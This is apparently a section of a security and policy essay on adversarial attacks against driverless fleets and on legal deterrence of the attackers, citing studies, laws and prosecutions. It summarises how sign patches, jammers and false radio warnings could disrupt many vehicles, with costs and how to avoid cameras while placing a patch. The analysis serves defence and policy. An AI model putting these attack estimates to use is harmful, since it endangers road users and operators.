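Waymo can restrict where its cars go much faster than it can change how they drive. After one empty car entered a flooded road on April 20, 2026, the company restricted all 3,791 vehicles the same day. If it found an adversarial patch on a sign at a junction, it could presumably keep its cars away from there within hours, while engineers worked on the model.

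A software fix may not last. Waymo finished updating its cars for freeway construction zones on June 29, 2026, but between October 1 and November 9 they had 11 more incidents in closed lanes. These may have had a different cause, but they are a reason to doubt that training a model on one adversarial pattern would protect it from the next.

The November recall also suggests how a few incidents could affect a whole fleet. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew freeway trips across the country. An attacker who caused a similar number of incidents with patches might get a similar result without fooling the other 4,477 cars. This would work only if everyone blamed the software, because if Waymo found a pattern on a sign in its recordings, it could take the sign down and keep the rest of its service running.

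### Jamming a city's delivery vehicles

An attacker could reach more vehicles by choosing his locations well. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) models this as a game between an attacker and driverless delivery vehicles. (A DoS, or denial-of-service, attack stops people from using a service.) The attacker places sensor jammers on selected roads, and a vehicle that encounters one loses ten minutes. He tries to make as many deliveries late as possible, while the vehicles choose routes to avoid the jammers. Both sides can change their strategy after each round.

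Shah and Nagaraja studied London using records of half a million courier deliveries made in 2007. When the vehicles took the shortest routes, an attacker with 30 units did best by jamming the roads shared by the largest number of those routes, which made 70% of deliveries late. The vehicles could defeat this attack by giving each road a random score and taking the route with the lowest total, which left no deliveries late. The attacker could then delay some deliveries again by jamming the few roads that link different parts of the city. At that point, neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Edinburgh and several other cities had no such equilibrium, and each side kept having a reason to switch.

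Shah and Nagaraja conclude that in many cities 10 to 30 units could delay at least 20% to 50% of deliveries even when vehicles used random routes. They put the cost at about £9,000 per unit, or roughly £250,000 for a city, but call their economic estimates very rough.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the attacker. His units can stay beside busy roads without the police removing them, and the vehicles don't learn which roads are under attack. The vehicles also don't coordinate, because Shah and Nagaraja assume that no single company owns them all. In London, 65% of the late deliveries under the shortest-route attack were delayed by more than 1.1 hours. At ten minutes per ambush, a vehicle would have to be ambushed at least seven times to lose that much time. A company like Waymo would see the first few stops and could close those roads on the map for every car. On the other hand, the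 model leaves out congestion, so a stalled vehicle never blocks the ones behind it.

The result supports the claim that a few locations can affect much of a city's traffic. It doesn't depend on a shared model, because a jammer works on any vehicle with the right kind of sensor. An attacker using a patch would also benefit from a busy road, but mainly because the first incident would happen sooner. With 500 passes a day instead of 50, he would wait about half an hour instead of five hours, but he would still cause only one incident if the operator removed the patch at once.

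### Could one deceived vehicle mislead others by radio?

Shuvo and Hossain suggest how an attack could affect cars that never pass it. Connected vehicles can broadcast safety messages by radio. In a second simulation, a car mistakes the picture on the road for an obstacle, brakes hard and sends emergency messages ten times a second instead of once. Every vehicle within 300 meters receives the messages and brakes or changes its route, which causes congestion.

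With the false warnings, the longest time that safety information went without an update on the radio network rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles, and to 321 milliseconds with 120. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 2 meters in the extra 151 milliseconds. That could matter in an emergency, but it is far less serious than disabling a fleet. The reported results don't include how many vehicles crashed because of the false warnings.

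The simulation assumes that the vehicles have these radios and act on the warnings they receive. Under those conditions, the attack could affect cars whose own perception works correctly, including cars running a different model. If each car that braked then sent its own warning, the error could spread from car to car, and Geer's calculation for infected computers would start to apply. But unlike an infected computer, a braking car doesn't become a permanent source of false warnings, and once other cars reach the spot, their sensors can show that the lane is clear.

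A network could also wait for several vehicles or roadside units to agree before passing on a warning. Shuvo and Hossain expect this to limit the spread of false alarms but delay genuine ones.

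## Legal penalties and the chance of being caught

An attacker risks prison, a fine or a lawsuit, in addition to the money he spends on a patch. In the example at the start, this expected penalty was $200 per placement, four times the cost of putting the patch up. Whether that figure is roughly right depends more on how often police would identify him and prosecutors would pursue the case than on the maximum sentences, which are long.

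### Three chances and a punishment

A court can punish an attacker only if the police identify him, prosecutors charge him and a judge or jury convicts him. So for one act

expected penalty = i·c·v·S

- i is the chance that the police identify him.
- c is the chance that prosecutors charge him once the police have identified him.
- v is the chance that a court convicts him once prosecutors have charged him.
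- S is what the punishment costs him, in money or its equivalent.

The $200 could come from i = 5%, c = 20%, v = 50% and S = $40,000. The operator can also sue him, which adds the amount he would have to pay multiplied by the chance that the operator identifies him, sues and collects.

The police are much more likely to identify an attacker who acts repeatedly. If they have a 5% chance of identifying the attacker for each act, their chance of doing so at least once in 30 acts is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. The table assumes that prosecutors bring one case for the whole series and that courts convict half of the people charged.

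| Acts | Police identify him at least once | Conviction, if prosecutors charge 20% of those identified | Conviction, if prosecutors charge 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 4% | 18% |
| 30 | 79% | 7.9% | 35% |
| 60 | 95% | 9.5% | 43% |

If prosecutors charge only a fifth of the people identified, the chance of conviction can't go above 10%, no matter how often the attacker strikes or how good the cameras are. Prosecutors haven't charged the man who eggs Waymos in Denver, even though police have video of him, so he has faced no legal penalty so far. Being identified can still hurt an attacker in other ways. For example, a company that leases him a car might take it back.

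The acts in a series aren't really independent. Someone who always uses the same car gives the police more evidence each time, while someone who wears a mask and comes on foot may be as hard to find after 30 acts as after one.

### Which laws a patch would break

The most severe US law that could apply, short of homicide law, is a federal one on destroying motor vehicles. Justia's *Destruction of motor vehicles or motor vehicle facilities* (2021) shows that it covers anyone who willfully damages, disables, destroys or tampers with a vehicle used in interstate commerce, either intending to endanger people on board or with reckless disregard for human life. FindLaw's *Destruction of motor vehicles or motor vehicle facilities* gives the maximum sentence as 20 years. A neighboring section allows life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies.

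The vehicle must be commercial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Destruction Of Motor Vehicles*, an archived guide for prosecutors, an appeals court held in 1995 that a vehicle qualifies if a business engaged in interstate commerce uses it. A robotaxi that never leaves San Francisco therefore probably counts, but a privately owned car used only for commuting doesn't.

It is less clear whether this law covers a patch. The guide also says the defendant must willfully cause the injury to the vehicle, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the car. If the car crashed, prosecutors could argue that the attacker had damaged it. If the car just waited ten minutes at a false stop sign, they would have to persuade a court that he had "disabled" or tampered with it, and that he had recklessly endangered someone.

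Computer-crime law has a similar gap. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and three colleagues argued that it is unclear whether the main US anti-hacking law applies to someone who fools a model without breaking into a computer. Three of the five had worked on the original stop-sign stickers.

Ordinary traffic law fits these attacks better. California prohibits attaching anything to an official traffic sign without permission, or displaying an imitation of one in view of a road, even if no car responds to it, but the usual punishment is a fine. California also makes it a misdemeanor to throw any substance at a vehicle on a public road, whether or not it does damage, so the lack of damage that Denver's prosecutors cited would matter less there.

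In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to intentionally interfere with a vehicle or a traffic sign, or to put something on a road, if a reasonable person would see that doing so was dangerous. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was hurt or anything was damaged.

| Law | Maximum prison sentence | Does it cover a patch that damages nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| US law on destroying commercial vehicles | 20 years, or life or death if someone dies | Unclear |
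| US law on computer crime | 10 years for a first offense of intentional damage, more if someone is hurt | Unclear |
| California law on vandalism | Three years if the damage reaches $400, otherwise one | Probably, if the patch defaces the sign |
| California law on traffic signs | Usually only a fine, unless someone is hurt | Yes |
| Road Traffic Act 1988 | Seven years | Yes, if the danger is obvious |

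California's newest robotaxi laws are aimed at operators. One lets police issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of driverless cars (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another allows fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 for operators whose cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). Neither adds a penalty for the person who caused the obstruction. If the fines also apply when someone traps a car on purpose, they will make the attack more attractive to anyone who wants to cost the company money.

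### The Florida stop sign

The closest precedent for a deadly attack on a road sign is a 1996 crash that involved no software. Shortly before midnight on February 7, three 18-year-olds drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, where their stop sign was lying at the side of the road. A truck hit their car and killed them.

Police charged three other young people with manslaughter and grand theft. All three admitted stealing 19 other signs, which one of them said they did "for a rush", according to The Spokesman-Review, but they denied touching that stop sign. A jury convicted them in May 1997. The judge told one of them that he didn't believe any of the three had meant to kill anyone. The Independent reported that he still sentenced them to 30 years, suspended after 15, though they could have received life.

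The manslaughter convictions were later overturned, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. A friend of the defendants withdrew his testimony that they had taken the signs the night before the crash. He said the prosecutor had threatened him, which she denied. Several witnesses said they had seen the sign down days earlier. One man had seen a truck backing toward it the day before the crash, and after lunch he found the sign on the ground. In March 2001 an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had made improper comments in its closing argument, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges two months later. The three had been free on bond during the appeal, and they eventually did community service for the thefts.

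The appeals court did not rule out manslaughter for removing a stop sign, so the case still suggests that someone who tampers with a sign as a prank risks a long sentence if a person dies, even if he never intended it. A prosecutor would have an easier case in one respect against someone who spent weeks computing a pattern to hide a stop sign from cars, because he couldn't say he didn't think about the traffic, as a teenager who steals a sign for his bedroom wall can. The prosecutor would still have to prove who put the pattern there and when, which is where the Florida case was weakest.

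### Arrests and lawsuits over robotaxis

People have gone to jail for attacking robotaxis. On June 26, 2024, an operator told San Francisco police that someone had slashed the tires of 20 of its cars in three days. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), investigators concluded that one suspect had used the same overdue rental car each time. They found the car that day with the suspect inside. The suspect then slashed its tires and those of the tow truck that had come for it.

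According to KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras*, the suspect was released two days later without posting bail. Police arrested him again on July 3 after connecting him to 17 more of the slashings, and this time a judge refused bail. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) said the Waymos' cameras had captured every incident.

Other investigations were slower or depended on bystanders. After a crowd burned a Waymo in Chinatown in February 2024, police took 46 days to search the home of a 14-year-old suspect, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update* (2024). Prosecutors filed charges, but Local News Matters' *San Francisco police identify teen suspected in Waymo autonomous vehicle arson case* (2024) reported that the juvenile probation department would decide whether to arrest him. In July 2026,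 Los Angeles officers arrested a man at the scene after someone reported him on top of a Waymo, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). San Francisco prosecutors charged a man in August 2025 over several attacks on Waymos in the South of Market district, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025).

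A large crowd probably gives attackers the best protection from prosecution. On June 17, 2025, after the Los Angeles protests in which people burned Waymos, prosecutors announced charges against 30 people. *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (Los Angeles County District Attorney, 2025) describes five of the cases, none involving a Waymo. One man allegedly set fire to a police SUV, among other things, and faced up to nine years and eight months. The other 25 cases are not described, so prosecutors may have charged someone over the Waymos too.

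Someone who acts alone in burning a robotaxi could expect harsher treatment. A man who set fire to a Tesla and a Tesla dealership in Mesa, Arizona, in April 2025 received five years in federal prison in January 2026. That was the mandatory minimum, according to *Mesa Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison for Setting Fire* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2026).

None of this gives a value for i, because police and newspapers mostly report cases with a suspect. The cases suggest that c is high when the damage is obvious and expensive. Slashed tires led to charges within days, while eggs thrown in Denver have led to no charges.

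Waymo also filed two lawsuits of its own in 2024, which Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages* calls its first over damaged cars. By Dodds' figures, Waymo wanted about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages over slashed tires on 19 cars. It wanted $46,000 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages from a Tesla owner who allegedly rammed one of its cars.

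In both suits the total is about four times the compensation. If Waymo identified only 5% of attackers, and always sued and collected, attackers would pay on average for 20% of the harm they did. The total would have to be 20 times the harm for them to pay, on average, for all of it. Collecting would also be difficult. The person accused of slashing the tires was in custody when Waymo sued, and the court documents listed no lawyer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to someone with a house or a company.

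### Cameras, and objects left by the road

A robotaxi films anyone who comes close enough to touch it, but the police still have to identify the person in the footage. In the tire-slashing case and in Denver, they made progress by tracing the attacker's car. Passengers are usually easier to identify because they book through an account.

An attacker who puts a patch on a sign, by contrast, may have left hours before a robotaxi sees it. Suppose robotaxis pass the sign 50 times a day at even intervals, or about once every 29 minutes. If the attacker needs ten minutes to put up the patch, there is a 35% chance that one passes during that time. The attacker can lower that chance by coming at night or starting just after one has passed.

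Recordings from the cars that pass before and after him would still show when the patch appeared, to within those 29 minutes if traffic is even. The police could then check doorbell and shop cameras for a person at the sign. Recordings like these would have been very useful in Florida, where witnesses disagreed about whether the stop sign had been down for hours or days. But someone has to notice the patch first, and if the operator spends three weeks looking for a software fault, the doorbell recordings may be gone.

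An attacker who tests his pattern on public roads gives up much of this advantage. If he made ten trial runs behind the same robotaxis, their cameras would record his license plate ten times, and an investigator who knew what the pattern was could search the recordings for a car that kept coming back.

The chance of being identified, i, is probably much lower for someone who places a patch than for someone who throws eggs, but the chance of being charged once identified, c, is probably much higher if the patch causes a crash. Suppose the police identify half of the people who throw eggs, and prosecutors charge 5% of those. For a patch that injures somebody, suppose the figures are 5% and 90%. The chance of a charge is then 2.5% for the eggs and 4.5% for the patch. The patch also carries a far longer sentence, so its expected penalty is higher even though the person who placed it is only a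 tenth as likely to be identified.

### Does a long sentence deter anyone?

In the formula, doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of identification. Real offenders don't seem to respond that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters many people. This fits Becker's view that offenders like risk, since someone who likes risk minds a small chance of a long sentence less than a large chance of a short one.

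The evidence that "certainty" deters crime concerns the chance of arrest. Nagin wrote that it has little bearing on whether a higher chance of conviction after an arrest also deters. An arrest is unpleasant even if prosecutors then drop the case. It is therefore a reasonable guess, but not an established finding, that identifying offenders without acting against them deters few people.

Laser strikes on aircraft are a useful comparison because a laser pointer is cheap and the person who aims one at a cockpit earns nothing from it. The maximum federal penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The US Federal Aviation Administration can add a fine of up to $11,000 per violation.

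Pilots reported 7,398 laser strikes in 2016, according to the FAA. They reported a record 13,304 in 2023, 41% more than in 2022 (FAA, *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers*, 2024). Reports then fell to 12,840 in 2024 and 10,994 in 2025 (FAA, *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row*, 2026). The maximum prison sentence was five years throughout this period.

Few people who point lasers at aircraft are punished. The FAA's yearly counts of laser strikes don't include prosecutions, but the Center for Investigative Reporting found in 2014 that fewer than 1% of the strikes reported from 2005 to 2013 had led to an arrest. If 0.5% of strikes end in a conviction and the average sentence is one year, the expected punishment is less than two days in prison per strike, and doubling the sentence would add less than two days more.

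This only weakly supports Nagin's conclusion, because strikes might have been even more common without the law, and part of the increase may come from pilots reporting more of them. The FAA credits the recent fall to pilots' reports, which it uses to work with the police in the worst areas. If that is right, a better chance of catching people reduced strikes after the threat of five years in prison had failed to. But the FAA has published no arrest figures to show this.

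A person who points a laser at an aircraft is usually far away and in the dark, so, like someone who leaves a patch by the road, he is harder to catch than someone who slashes a robotaxi's tires. But a helicopter crew can often see where a beam comes from and direct officers to it. Los Angeles prosecutors charged a man who allegedly pointed a green laser at a police helicopter several times during the 2025 protests, and he faced up to three years under state law.

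The federal laser law covers only aircraft. To charge someone who aimed a laser at a robotaxi's lidar, prosecutors would have to use one of the other laws, and the same doubts would arise about whether he had damaged anything.

### Who is easiest to deter?

An attacker is easy to deter if the police can trace him, he has a lot to lose, and he thinks about either before acting. The table ranks the attackers discussed so far from easiest to hardest to deter. The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows could easily be in the opposite order.

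| Attacker | What could identify him | Effect of the threat of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Employees, messages | Strong, since executives could lose their careers and the company its permits |
| Short seller | Brokerage account | Strong, since he calculates and has assets to lose |
| Prankster | Booking account, his own posts | Fairly strong, since he wants only some fun |
| Insurance fraudster | Name on the claim | Moderate, since he calculates but is used to the risk |
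| Displaced driver or campaigner | License plate, recordings | Moderate, since he has a livelihood or a cause to protect but may be angry |
| Robber, kidnapper or extortionist | Payment, stolen goods | Weak, since he already risks a long sentence |
| Angry vandal or rioter | Recordings | Weak, since he acts on impulse or in a crowd |
| Terrorist | Claim of responsibility | Very weak, since he may expect to die or want a trial |
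| Foreign state or army | Captured agents | Almost none, since courts can't reach those who give the orders |

A new law against perception attacks would hardly deter a robber. If he already faces ten years for armed robbery, another two for fooling the car won't matter much to him. Even a small fine could deter a prankster, provided he expects to have to pay it.

The angry vandal is hard to deter for a different reason. Someone who slashes the tires of a tow truck while the police are on their way is probably not weighing the possible penalties. The lawyer for the person accused of slashing Waymo's tires said the client was "in need of help and not jail".

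Legal penalties threaten the people a state hires more than the state itself. An army that paints its trucks commits no crime, and intelligence officers are safe from prosecution in their own country, but a recruit who puts up patches for a few thousand euros can go to prison. The state can replace him, though it would have to pay new recruits more if the police regularly caught earlier ones.

The insurance fraudster's chance of being caught is the hardest to judge. He can't stay anonymous, because he needs an insurer to pay him or his passengers, but he is caught only if someone recognizes the crime. The New Orleans ring was able to stage crashes for about 13 years under the names of real claimants because, for most of that time, nobody proved that the crashes were staged. An operator could make detection more likely by checking what was printed on the other car before settling a claim.
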